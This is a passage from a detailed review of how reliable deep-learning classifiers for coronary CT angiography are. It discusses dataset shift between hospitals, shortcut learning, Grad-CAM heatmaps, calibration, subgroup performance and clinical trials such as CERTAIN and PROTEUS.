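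The software flags trees that are incomplete. In a separate check on 800 scans, it named all four main vessels correctly in 89.5% of the unflagged trees and 51.0% of the flagged ones. A hospital could have a person check the flagged scans, but in the external data that would have meant checking 64 of the 118 scans.

A classifier that takes the whole scan as input, such as *CORA*, avoids these failures but is still affected by dataset shift. *CORA* performed worse on non-calcified plaque at other hospitals.

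### What one-hospital training leaves out

A network learns to ignore an image characteristic only if that characteristic varies in the training data without affecting the label. If every training scan comes from one scanner with one kernel, nothing in training discourages the network from relying on that kernel's noise pattern or on a particular brightness of the blood. An internal test can't reveal this reliance, because its scans come from the same scanner and kernel.

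CT scans can differ more between hospitals than between patients with and without a disease. *Taming Domain Shift in Multi-source CT-Scan Classification*, a 2025 paper on input-space standardization for chest CT, describes scans of COVID-19 patients from different hospitals that differed more from each other than scans of uninfected patients from a single hospital did.

Training at a single hospital also limits a model to that hospital's patients and reporting habits. *CORA*'s labelled training patients all came from Northwestern Memorial Hospital, and 42% were women and 65% were White, compared with 49% and 82% at the eight outside hospitals. The share with non-calcified plaque was almost the same (43% and 44%), so a change in prevalence cannot explain why the AUC for that task fell from 0.79 to 0.71. The scanners, the kinds of plaque or the labels may have differed. The labels came from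 radiologists' reports, and radiologists at one hospital may mention a faint plaque that those at another would leave out. It isn't possible to tell these explanations apart from the published results.

Training at one hospital doesn't always reduce accuracy at others. Meng and colleagues' system seems to have been developed at a single centre, yet it did about as well on 256 patients from another hospital. For a stenosis of 50% or more, sensitivity was 91.9% at the training hospital and 88.0% at the outside hospital, while specificity was 93.2% and 94.5%, respectively. The paper reports that 83.2% of the outside patients had such a stenosis, but the predictive values imply about 36%, so the prevalence was probably similar at both hospitals.

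Two features of the study may explain the good result. The training hospital used an unusually varied set of scanners, since the scanner counts for the whole study imply that its test patients were scanned on machines from at least three manufacturers. The same team of cardiologists also read the scans from both hospitals, which largely rules out a concept shift. However, the researchers excluded unreadable scans, including 21 of 277 at the outside hospital, and most of them worked for Infervision. Still, the result suggests that the variety of the training scans matters more than the number of hospitals.

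### Remedies and their limits

The obvious remedy is to train on scans from many hospitals, but pooling is complicated by differences in scanners, doses and reconstruction settings between centres, as *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) points out. If disease is much more common at some hospitals than at others, a network can also learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. For example, if 80% of hospital A's patients and 20% of hospital B's have a stenosis, a network could reach 80% accuracy on equal numbers of patients from each just by recognising the hospital.

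Large hospitals can also dominate training. Suppose hospital A supplies 900 scans with an average penalty for errors of 0.2, and hospital B supplies 100 with an average of 0.8. The overall average is 0.26, which hides the poor results on hospital B's scans. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) gives more weight to groups on which the network does badly. If the two hospitals were weighted equally, the average would be 0.5, and hospital B's errors would count for half of the weighting instead of a tenth. Reweighting needs no extra scans, but it can only rebalance the variety already in the data.

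Augmentation varies the brightness, noise or sharpness of training scans, but developers can simulate only the differences they think of. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which combining many such changes helped networks outline organs on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. The benefit shrank considerably when the training set was small and came from too few sites, which is when developers most need it. *AngioDG* (2025), on X-ray angiograms, also warns that augmenting data from a single source may not guarantee good results elsewhere. *CORA* used a related method, pretraining on artificial plaque, but its performance still dropped on non-calcified plaque.

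Harmonisation makes scans from different hospitals look more alike before the network processes them. To measure the differences, researchers can scan a phantom, an artificial body with known contents, on many machines. Since the phantom never changes, any difference between the images comes from the equipment or its settings. But a phantom may not reproduce every difference that matters in people. In Park's study, the reconstruction methods gave comparable calcium scores on a cardiac phantom but different scores in patients. Harmonisation can't restore detail that a scanner never captured, and it doesn't correct for differences in disease prevalence or labelling between hospitals.

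Local fine-tuning, in which a hospital continues training the network on its own labelled scans, is the only one of these remedies that can address all three kinds of shift, because it can adapt the network to the hospital's images, mix of patients and definition of a stenosis. But a network that learns this definition from local reports will also learn their mistakes, such as the apparent over-reporting of obstructive stenosis at PROMISE's local sites.

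There is little evidence for fine-tuning on CCTA. None of the studies described here measured a finished stenosis classifier's accuracy at a new hospital before and after local training. A hospital that tries fine-tuning also needs a separate group of its own patients for testing, and would have to repeat the work after changing its scanner or reconstruction software. Hospitals usually can't retrain commercial products at all. Different products may also disagree with each other. In *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues (2026) found three small studies that measured plaque in the same patients with different software, and all three showed systematic differences. A hospital that switches products may therefore see its results shift even if its scanner and patients stay the same.

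## Reliability concerns from across medical imaging AI

Much of what researchers know about how imaging AI fails comes from outside cardiology, especially from chest X-rays, which are available in large public collections. Some networks recognised the hospital instead of the disease, and some ranked patients well but gave badly wrong probabilities. Accuracy usually falls at new hospitals, and heatmaps meant to explain a network's decision can be misleading. CCTA researchers have tested for some of these problems but have barely looked for others.

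### Networks that recognise the hospital

In shortcut learning, a model relies on something that accompanies a disease in the training data but isn't a sign of it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share of X-rays labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

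The combined AUC of 0.931 is misleading even for the two training systems, since the same network had an AUC of only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The combined figure is higher because it also counts pairs with one film from each system, where ranking the Mount Sinai film higher is usually correct.

A program that used only the hospital's name would do well on such a test. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia films in the two collections and 20.1% of the films without pneumonia. Treating every Mount Sinai film as positive therefore gives a sensitivity of 91.5%, a specificity of 79.9% and an AUC of (0.915 + 0.799) ÷ 2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test films.

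Networks can easily identify where a film came from. One that the team trained for this purpose correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. The metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the film was an obvious clue, but it wasn't necessary. When the team divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

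To test whether the network used this information, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. Overall prevalence was 5% in every set, and the sets differed only in how the cases were split between the systems.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
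| 1% / 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The network did better on the internal test the more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis. The decline at Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia.

Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used different manufacturers' machines, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%).

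### The COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took all their positive radiographs from one source and all their negative radiographs from another, so a network could score perfectly just by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a training set of this kind, with 408 positive radiographs from scientific publications and websites and negative radiographs from the NIH. A network trained on this set lost half of its predictive performance on radiographs from Spain. Simpler networks lost as much, so the size of the network did not explain the drop.

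The team then swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative film. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative film and divided them by about 280 for the positive film. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. These are single examples, but they show directly that the marker influenced the prediction.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that an external test can miss a shortcut. Patients with and without COVID-19 were positioned differently in both the American and the Spanish data, so some of the network's remaining accuracy in Spain may have come from positioning.

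Better data collection helps prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect irrelevant differences between positive and negative films. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This check can miss other kinds of shortcut.

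### Recent evidence on shortcuts

Researchers find information about equipment in almost every network they examine. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested 11 networks that process images of blood cells. A simple classifier identified the scanner from the networks' internal features with an average score of 0.997, compared with 0.25 for guessing. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that the site of a brain scan can be identified even from the features of an untrained network, so the information is already in the images.

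Differences in scanner or reconstruction kernel may obscure signs of disease. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) used several CT models to search for scans similar to a given one, and all performed near chance. The paper's explanation is that the scans a model ranks as most similar may share a scanner or reconstruction kernel rather than a medical finding.

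But a network can contain information about the hospital or scanner without using it for diagnosis. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes an experiment on microscope images in which Zhang added a processing step to hide which hospital an image came from. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of the diagnostic performance didn't depend on knowing the hospital. The blood-cell study found almost no correlation (−0.09) between how easily the scanner could be identified and how much accuracy a network lost on other datasets. This is weak evidence, though, because all 11 networks scored so close to 1 on scanner identification that their scores barely varied.

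Studies of chest drains show how hard it is to measure a network's reliance on a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so a network trained to detect collapsed lungs may learn to detect the drain instead. In an earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a network had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined a ResNet-50 that had been part of a larger model and found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They still saw signs of a shortcut, because the network's confidence rose sharply in its later layers, as it does in networks trained on artificial shortcuts such as a coloured square.

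But drains can't explain most of that network's accuracy. In the test set, 63% of films with a collapsed lung and 46% of those without were labeled as showing a drain, so a program that only detected drains would have had an AUC of about 0.59, compared with the network's overall AUC of 0.839. The drain labels are doubtful, since three of five films that the team inspected contained a drain that had not been labeled.

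None of the CCTA studies described here tested a classifier for shortcuts by altering scans or hiding their source. Shortcuts are a plausible risk because a hospital might scan emergency patients on one machine and outpatients on another, and the two groups would differ in how much disease they have. Straightened artery images leave out markers and most of the body, but Zech and colleagues' result for small regions suggests that a classifier could identify the machine from image texture alone. *CORA*'s labelled training scans all came from one hospital, so it could not have learned from them that disease is more common at one hospital than another. It could still have learned that disease is more common in scans from one of that hospital's machines than another.

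Even data from a single scanner can contain a shortcut if researchers scan diseased and healthy patients at different times. In photoacoustic imaging, which combines light and ultrasound, ageing sensors, repairs and software updates can all leave traces in the images, according to *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*.

The closest work on heart CT is *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, a study of tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect present from birth. The researchers matched patients and controls by age and reconstruction kernel so that the network couldn't use either to infer the diagnosis. The AUC was 0.829, or 0.811 after a correction for the testing method. They didn't train a second network on unmatched patients, so it is unknown how much the matching affected the AUC.

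### Losses on external tests across radiology

Most radiology networks do worse at new hospitals. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies of 86 algorithms that had an external test. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, more than 80% of the algorithms performed worse on external data, and 24% substantially worse.

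If changing hospitals made no difference, about half of the scores would fall by chance and half would rise. More than 80% of the 86 algorithms scored lower, which is far too many to be chance. But the change of hospital may not explain the whole drop. Leakage, or reporting the best of several models, can inflate an internal score, and an inflated score would also fall on new data.

*Radiology artificial intelligence* covers 535 studies from 2015 to 2019, of which only 77 (14%) allowed a direct comparison between internal and external results. Performance was 6% lower on average in the external tests, but individual results ranged from 4% better to 44% worse, so the average is a poor guide to the risk at any one hospital.

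Not every field shows a clear loss of accuracy in external tests. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* found a pooled AUC of 0.93 (0.91 to 0.95) in studies with internal tests and 0.90 (0.87 to 0.92) in studies with external tests. Combining the two margins of error gives a difference of 0.03, with an interval from about 0 to 0.06. Sensitivity was lower in the external tests (83% against 89%), while specificity was slightly higher (85% against 83%). The two pools contain different studies, so the comparison doesn't show how any one model's accuracy changes at a new hospital.

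All three reviews cover models from before mid-2022. The few paired CCTA results are just as mixed. *CORA* lost accuracy on non-calcified plaque, while Meng and colleagues' system did about as well at another hospital. There are too few of these paired results to estimate an average loss of accuracy for CCTA.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Many developers, including Candemir and colleagues, Cheung and colleagues and *CORA*'s developers, publish heatmaps to show that their network relies on the right part of the image. A common method is Grad-CAM, which uses the feature maps from the network's last convolutional layer. Each feature map is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one filter responded at each position.

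Grad-CAM first works out how much each feature map matters to the diagnosis. It calculates the gradient, meaning how much the network's score for "diseased" would change if the map's value at a position rose slightly, and averages this over all positions:

wₖ = average over all positions i of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i),

where y is the score and Aₖ is the k-th feature map. It then adds up the maps with these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

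heat(i) = max(0, Σ wₖ × Aₖ(i)).

For example, a heatmap might combine two feature maps at three positions along an artery. The first map has values of 4, 1 and 0 and a weight of 0.5, and the second has values of 0, 2 and 5 and a weight of −0.2. The weighted totals are 2.0, 0.1 and −1.0. Negative totals are set to zero, so the heatmap values are 2.0, 0.1 and 0, and the first position is the brightest.

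The map shows where features that raise the score are strong, but not what those features are. A highlight on a plaque could mean that the network responded to the plaque's shape, or to the noise that a particular reconstruction kernel produces around anything bright. The map is also coarse. In Candemir and colleagues' network, each position in the last convolutional layer draws on a stretch of artery about 38 voxels long.

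### Testing the heatmaps

Unlike most developers, Candemir and colleagues compared their heatmaps with an expert's markings. They argue that highlights on plaque confirm that the network used signs of disease and "not some arbitrary parameter". In 191 of 218 diseased arteries, the heatmap overlapped the area the expert had marked. It also highlighted wrong places in 105 of the 218, which the team attributes to artefacts.

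The figure of 191 is less impressive than it seems because the heatmaps covered so much of each artery. The paper's counts of overlapping pixels add up to 76,300, which is 218 × 350, so each pixel is apparently one position along an artery. The heatmaps highlighted 42,045 of these positions (55%), while the expert marked 25,407 (33%).

| | Heatmaps | Same amount of highlighting, placed at random |
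|---|---|---|
| Share of the expert's markings that was highlighted | 77% | 55% |
| Share of the highlighting that fell on the expert's markings | 47% | 33% |

The heatmaps matched the expert's markings better than chance, but more than half of the highlighting fell outside those markings. If some of the 350 positions were empty slices added to short arteries, the margin over chance may be even smaller. The team made heatmaps only for diseased arteries that the network classified correctly. Heatmaps of its false positives might have shown what caused those errors.

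*CORA* claims that its Grad-CAM maps show an understanding of coronary anatomy and disease "rather than relying on spurious background correlations". The preprint supports this with example images but doesn't report how often the highlighted regions matched real plaque. The model takes in the whole scan, so a highlight on a coronary artery is stronger evidence than it would be in an image that contains little besides the artery. But a few selected examples can't rule out that the model relies on spurious correlations in other patients.

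Plausible heatmaps aren't enough to show that a network is reliable. Using a different method, Expected Gradients, DeGrave and colleagues found that some of their network's heatmaps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look for COVID-19. Yet they attribute only a minority of the network's performance to real signs of the disease. Someone who saw only the lung heatmaps could easily have trusted the network. Other heatmaps highlighted the left/right markers and the edges of the film, so the method was still useful for raising suspicion.

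Vision transformers, a newer design, may have a related weakness. They divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them. *Beyond Classification* (2026) argues that they can classify an image correctly even though their overall summary of it is only weakly tied to the diseased area. *CORA* and the work of Candemir and colleagues use convolutional networks, so the argument applies to them only by analogy.

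One way to check a heatmap method is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers. If the maps still highlight plaques, the highlights come from the image rather than from anything the network learned. Calcium is bright enough that this could happen. Neither Candemir and colleagues nor *CORA* reports such a check.

A more direct test would change the scan itself, as DeGrave and colleagues did. *CORA*'s developers could use their existing program to add artificial plaque to a clear artery, or they could erase real plaque, and then measure how much the predicted probability changes. Erasing real plaque would be the better test, because *CORA* learned from artificial plaque during pretraining.

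### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

Calibration has to be measured separately from AUC. Dividing every predicted probability by four would leave the AUC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% chance of disease would get a prediction of 10%.

Zech and colleagues measured calibration by relating the observed frequency of pneumonia to the predicted probability. In a well-calibrated model the slope of this relationship is 1. When the network trained at Mount Sinai read NIH films, the slope was 0.047, so a rise of 20 percentage points in the prediction meant a rise of about one point in actual pneumonia. When the network trained at NIH read Mount Sinai films, the slope was 10.4. The AUCs, 0.717 and 0.695, were mediocre but did not reveal errors this large. Much of the miscalibration comes from the difference in pneumonia prevalence between the two systems, which a hospital could correct for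 if it knew its own prevalence.

Pedersen and colleagues found poor calibration in classifiers with higher AUCs, which ranged from 0.839 to 0.905 across three tasks. All the classifiers were miscalibrated to some degree. Calibration was worst for detecting a collapsed lung in a Spanish dataset where only 0.4% of X-rays showed one, but the calibration curve is unreliable with so few cases.

The Swedish CCTA study found poor calibration for the right coronary artery even in an internal test. *CORA*'s preprint reports no calibration results, even though its predictions of heart events within 30 days would be most useful as probabilities.

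Another CCTA experiment shows that a classifier's predictions can change while its AUC stays nearly the same. In *How scan parameter choice affects deep learning-based coronary artery disease assessment*, Denzinger, Wels and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the raw scan data of 500 patients in seven ways, so that only the image processing differed. The team, which included employees of the scanner maker Siemens, had trained the classifier on 2,596 scans reconstructed with one medium-sharp kernel.

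The classifier gives each patient a continuous score, scaled so that one unit equals one CAD-RADS grade. Changing the reconstruction typically moved a patient's score by 0.23 of a grade (one standard deviation). This figure fell to 0.12 when the team reused the artery centrelines from the standard images, so tracing the arteries, rather than the classifier, caused much of the instability. The largest changes, 0.31 of a grade, occurred with a setting that stacks images from successive heartbeats without blending the overlaps. Only 55 training scans had used this setting.

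Sharper kernels also shifted the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 of a grade. If patients' scores were spread evenly within each grade, a shift of 0.10 would move about one patient in ten into a neighbouring grade. Yet the AUC for separating patients with any disease from those without was 0.957 with the standard settings and never fell below 0.937. For obstructive disease it was 0.971 and never fell below 0.964. A hospital that monitored only the AUC could therefore miss a change that altered some patients' grades. All the scans came from one centre and one scanner model, so the experiment did not test changes between manufacturers.

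### Results for women and ethnic groups

A classifier can also perform poorly in a smaller group of patients despite a good overall score. Suppose 80 of 100 diseased patients are men, and a classifier detects disease in 90% of the men and 70% of the women. Its overall sensitivity is 86%, and readers would need a separate figure for women to see that it misses disease in three in ten of them. A difference of this kind is plausible in CCTA because women's coronary arteries are narrower on average, and all three severe narrowings that AI-QCT missed in Hassan and colleagues' study were in arteries under 2 mm wide.

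Calibration can differ between groups even if accuracy doesn't. Suppose 40% of men and 20% of women in a clinic have a stenosis, and a network's probabilities are well calibrated for men. If the disease looks the same in both sexes and the network ignores sex, a woman with a predicted probability of 50% has only a 27% chance of having a stenosis, because the prevalence is lower in women.

In that example, a network that recognised the patient's sex could give better probabilities. Networks can recover such information, and *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* cites work in which they identified patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans. However, a network may use sex or race in place of signs of disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that classifiers for Alzheimer's disease did so on brain MRI. *Adaptation of Foundation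 Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that removing all trace of a patient's group to prevent this can also remove real differences in how disease appears.

Some studies have found no performance gaps between patient groups. Pedersen and colleagues saw no notable difference in AUC between men and women for their network, which detects collapsed lungs. In CCTA, Xu and colleagues found no significant difference by sex in the performance of Shukun's software, but their test was too small to rule one out.

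*CORA*'s developers recorded the sex and race of all 2,108 external test patients but did not report accuracy by either. The test included 1,025 women and 1,083 men, enough to detect a difference in AUC of about 0.05 between the sexes for non-calcified plaque, but only 126 Black patients and 82 Asian patients. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.71 in the Black patients would have a margin of error of about ±0.09, so even a breakdown by race could have missed a substantial gap.

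## Prospective studies and trials of AI in coronary CT care

Even a classifier that is accurate across hospitals and patient groups helps patients only if it improves the doctor's reading of the scan, the better reading changes a decision, and the new decision leads to better health. No completed randomised trial appears to have tested any of these steps for AI stenosis reading on CCTA. Most of the evidence comes from non-randomised studies and from trials of related techniques.

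### Agreement between readers

Farì and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers agree more on CAD-RADS grades when they use AI. Their retrospective study, described by Yee in *AI improves interreader CAD-RADS agreement on CCTA*, included 623 patients scanned between 2010 and 2019. One radiologist graded all the scans both with and without a deep-learning program, and a second did the same for a random 274 of them. The team treated the grades in 362 existing reports as those of a third reader.

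The two radiologists agreed on 202 of the 274 patients (73.7%) without the program and 224 (81.8%) with it. The first radiologist's agreement with the existing reports rose from 77.9% to 84.5%.

Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because two readers who accepted every grade the program proposed would agree on every patient even if many of the grades were wrong. The comparison with the existing reports is more persuasive, because the doctors who wrote them presumably had no access to the program. But those reports also contain errors, and the published comparison includes no catheter test to show which grades were correct. Farì and colleagues call for studies of the program's clinical impact.

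### A planned randomised trial in emergency departments

A Korean trial, NCT07235657, would provide stronger evidence about reading CCTA with AI. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI-Assisted Interpretation of Cardiac CT in the Emergency Department*, researchers at Yonsei University plan to enrol about 530 people with chest pain and an intermediate risk score at two hospitals in Seoul. Emergency doctors will read the CCTA with the AI program Angiomics for about half of the patients, chosen at random, and without it for the rest. ClinicalTrials.Veeva and a second directory, Tundra Space, both list the trial as not yet enrolling patients.

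The main outcome is the negative predictive value (NPV) of the emergency doctors' readings, with a consensus of radiologists as the reference standard. The researchers need 181 negative readings in each group. At that number, an NPV of 95% would mean about nine missed patients, and an NPV of 99% about two.

Doctors can raise their NPV by calling fewer scans negative. If they cleared only the 100 patients who looked healthiest and one of them had disease, their NPV would be 99%, but they would send 81 more people for further tests than doctors who cleared 181. The researchers will also measure sensitivity and specificity, which would reveal this.

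The reference standard is also questionable. The registry entry justifies it by citing 98–99% agreement between expert radiologists and ICA, which is hard to reconcile with the pooled specificity of 78% for human-read CCTA that Yoshida and colleagues cite. The listed outcomes don't include admissions, later tests or heart attacks, so the trial could show that AI improves emergency doctors' readings, but not that patients do better.

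### Doctors' plans before and after AI-QCT

The largest study of how AI results affect doctors' decisions is CERTAIN, which Nurmohamed, Cole and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of atherosclerosis imaging-quantitative computed tomography on diagnostic certainty, downstream testing*. Five American centres with expert CCTA readers enrolled consecutive outpatients with heart symptoms. Doctors first used the centre's own reading of the scan to complete a questionnaire about each patient's diagnosis and planned care. They then saw the AI-QCT results, including an estimate of whether blood flow was limited, and completed the questionnaire again. The analysis covers 750 patients and excludes 25 whose scans the team could not upload.

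| Doctors' answers | Before AI-QCT | After AI-QCT |
|---|---|---|
| Stenosis of 50% or more | 203 | 186 |
| No plaque | 159 | 58 |
| No further test or procedure needed | 539 | 578 |
| Stent or bypass surgery planned | 54 | 90 |
| Procedure likely, type undecided | 144 | 66 |
| Start a statin or raise the dose | 221 | 283 |
| Start aspirin | 235 | 289 |
| Completely confident in the CAD-RADS grade | 98 | 529 |

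Doctors changed at least one answer about diagnosis or care for 428 patients (57.1%). They changed the CAD-RADS grade for 295, but 107 of those changes were from grade 0 (no disease) to grade 1, and neither grade calls for another heart test. In 91 patients (12%), the new grade crossed the 50% stenosis threshold, upwards in 37 and downwards in 54. Doctors didn't simply copy the software, since they kept grade 0 for 53 patients while it found only nine free of disease.

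The main result is a 37.1% fall in the need for further testing. Before seeing AI-QCT, doctors planned further tests for 155 patients, including FFR-CT, a software estimate of FFR made from the existing CT scan, for 141 of them. AI-QCT supplies its own estimate of limited flow, so part of the fall comes from replacing one company's software with another's. The number of patients who needed nothing further rose by 39, or about 5% of the total.

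The figures for procedures are also unclear. Nurmohamed and colleagues report that 16.2% fewer patients needed a procedure, but in their own breakdown the number falls from 198 to 156, a drop of 21%. Definite plans for a stent or bypass increased, and the overall fall came from the undecided group. The paper acknowledges that some of those patients might have avoided a procedure anyway after an ordinary flow test.

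The abstract overstates the change in medication. It reports that AI-QCT led to new or increased statins "in an additional 28.1%" of patients and to aspirin in an additional 23.0%, but those percentages are relative increases in the number of prescriptions. Of the 750 patients, 62 (8.3%) received the extra statin prescriptions and 54 (7.2%) received the extra aspirin prescriptions.

None of these changes can be counted as a benefit, because CERTAIN had neither a reference test to show whether the new diagnoses were right nor follow-up to show whether the new treatments helped patients. More aspirin, for example, could prevent some heart attacks and cause some serious bleeding. If AI led doctors to change 100 treatment plans, a before-and-after questionnaire would show 100 changes whether 70 of the new plans were better and 30 worse, or 30 were better and 70 worse.

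The design also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of a second look. In the SCOT-HEART substudy, one reader classified 13% of patients differently on a second reading without AI, using three categories (no disease, non-obstructive and obstructive). Doctors in CERTAIN classified 27% differently by the same categories. They had just given their first answers, so they may have been less likely to change their minds by chance, but only a comparison group that took a second look without AI could show how much of the change was due to AI.

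The rise in confidence has the same weakness, since doctors can be confident and wrong. The doctors also knew which of their answers came after the AI result, and all of them had used AI-QCT before. Cleerly sponsored the study and employed four of its authors. Nurmohamed and colleagues describe the results as hypothesis-generating and call for randomised trials.

Plans recorded on a questionnaire may differ from the care patients receive. In *Artificial intelligence-enhanced computed tomography coronary angiography in stable chest pain*, Crichton, Glover and colleagues (2026) followed 50 consecutive patients at a British hospital whose CCTA showed a stenosis of 30–90%. They ran three AI tools on the scans: FFR-CT, a plaque measurement, and a risk score based partly on the fat around the arteries. Of the 22 patients whose FFR-CT result suggested limited flow, six went on to have ICA, three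 of them urgently.

Prescriptions for cholesterol-lowering drugs did not differ significantly between patients whom the tools rated as high-risk and the rest. There was little room for a difference because 80% of all patients had a prescription and another 8% could not tolerate the drugs. Of the 18 patients with a lot of plaque, 17 (94%) had a statin, compared with roughly 23 of the other 32 (72%) on some cholesterol-lowering drug. The study was so small that a gap of this size could still be chance.

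### A randomised trial in heart ultrasound

Unlike CERTAIN, PROTEUS, a British trial by Upton and colleagues, compared decisions in randomly assigned groups. It tested AI for stress echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart during exercise or after a drug that makes the heart work harder. Doctors look for parts of the heart wall that move poorly under stress, a sign of insufficient blood flow. The software, EchoGo Pro, uses the same images to estimate whether the patient has severe coronary disease.

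*AI may benefit decision making in less experienced clinicians assessing heart ultrasounds* reports a trial that randomly assigned 2,341 patients at 20 centres to two groups. In one group, doctors decided as usual whether to refer the patient for invasive coronary angiography. In the other, they also received the AI report. A referral counted as correct if the patient turned out to have severe disease that needed treatment. A decision not to refer counted as wrong if the patient had an acute heart event or died within six months.

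| | Usual decision | With AI report |
|---|---|---|
| Referred, correctly | 27 | 34 |
| Referred, incorrectly | 9 | 15 |
| Not referred, later event | 22 | 19 |
| Sensitivity | 27 ÷ 49 = 55% | 34 ÷ 53 = 64% |
| Share of referrals that were correct | 27 ÷ 36 = 75% | 34 ÷ 49 = 69% |

PROTEUS was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI-assisted decisions were not much worse than ordinary ones. According to Upton, quoted by Medicom Publishers, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUC could not fall below −0.05. The AUC was 0.63 with AI and 0.55 without, a difference of 0.09 after rounding. The interval ran from −0.22 to 0.39, so the trial missed its target by a wide margin.

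This result is inconclusive about whether AI made decisions better or worse, because the interval includes both a large harm and a large benefit. The interval is so wide because doctors referred only 85 patients, far fewer than the team had planned for.

The European Society of Cardiology reports that Upton believes AI may still help less experienced doctors and in difficult cases. The evidence is tentative. Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-augmented decision-making failed to show non-inferiority*, call the improvement at centres that perform few of these scans significant, but the interval of −0.02 to 0.62 includes zero.

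A follow-up study helps explain why the software had so little effect despite encouraging results in earlier accuracy tests. Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, examined 854 of the trial's patients. In 222 cases (26%), the doctor had no usable AI report, mostly because the software rejected the images. In another 512 (60%), the software and the cardiologist agreed. The report could have given the doctor a reason to decide differently in only the remaining 120 cases (14%).

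The doctor also has to accept the AI's answer, and the answer has to be right:

net share of decisions improved = share with disagreement × share in which the doctor follows the AI × (share of those in which the AI is right − share in which it is wrong).

For example, suppose the AI and the doctor disagree about 14% of patients, and the doctor follows the AI in 30% of those cases and is right to do so 60% of the time. The net improvement is 0.14 × 0.30 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.0084, or about eight more correct decisions per 1,000 patients, which a trial would need a great many patients to detect.

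Mahdavi and colleagues also surveyed 61 British cardiologists about AI tools in general. When an AI result contradicted their diagnosis, the cardiologists tended to keep their own view and look for more evidence, such as another test or a second opinion. AI could therefore increase testing even when doctors don't defer to it. Disagreement was more common in patients with high blood pressure, diabetes or known coronary disease.

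*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, a smaller experiment concerning a narrowed heart valve, found similar caution among its five cardiologists, none of whom consistently accepted the AI's advice. Their average AUC rose from 0.865 to 0.883, a difference that could be due to chance.

The PROTEUS results don't show how well an AI stenosis reader would work, because ultrasound differs from CCTA. CCTA software may reject fewer scans, for instance. But with either type of scan, software can change a decision only when it gives an answer that the doctor did not already have and is willing to accept.

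### AI measurements and later heart events

Researchers have also studied whether AI measurements on CCTA predict patients' later outcomes. *AI-Driven Quantitative Coronary CT Angiography in Suspected Coronary Artery Disease* (van Rosendael, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2026) reports on CONFIRM2, a registry of people who had the scan for clinical reasons. The main analysis covered 3,551 patients with symptoms at 18 centres in 11 countries. Over a median of 4.3 years, 167 of them (4.7%) died or had a heart attack, stroke, heart failure, a hospital stay for unstable chest pain, or a stent or bypass more than 90 days after the scan.

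The team tested 24 AI-QCT measurements and found that two of them, percentage stenosis and non-calcified plaque volume, independently predicted events. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events between groups (1 means no difference), was 1.25 for every 10 percentage points of stenosis and 1.07 for every 50 mm³ of non-calcified plaque. A patient with a 60% stenosis would therefore have about 2.4 times the event rate of an otherwise similar patient with a 20% stenosis (1.25⁴).

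A standard clinical score based on age, sex, symptoms and risk factors had an AUC of 0.63 for predicting events. Adding the two AI measurements raised the AUC to 0.76. The published interval for that figure, 0.77 to 0.80, must contain a misprint because it doesn't include 0.76.

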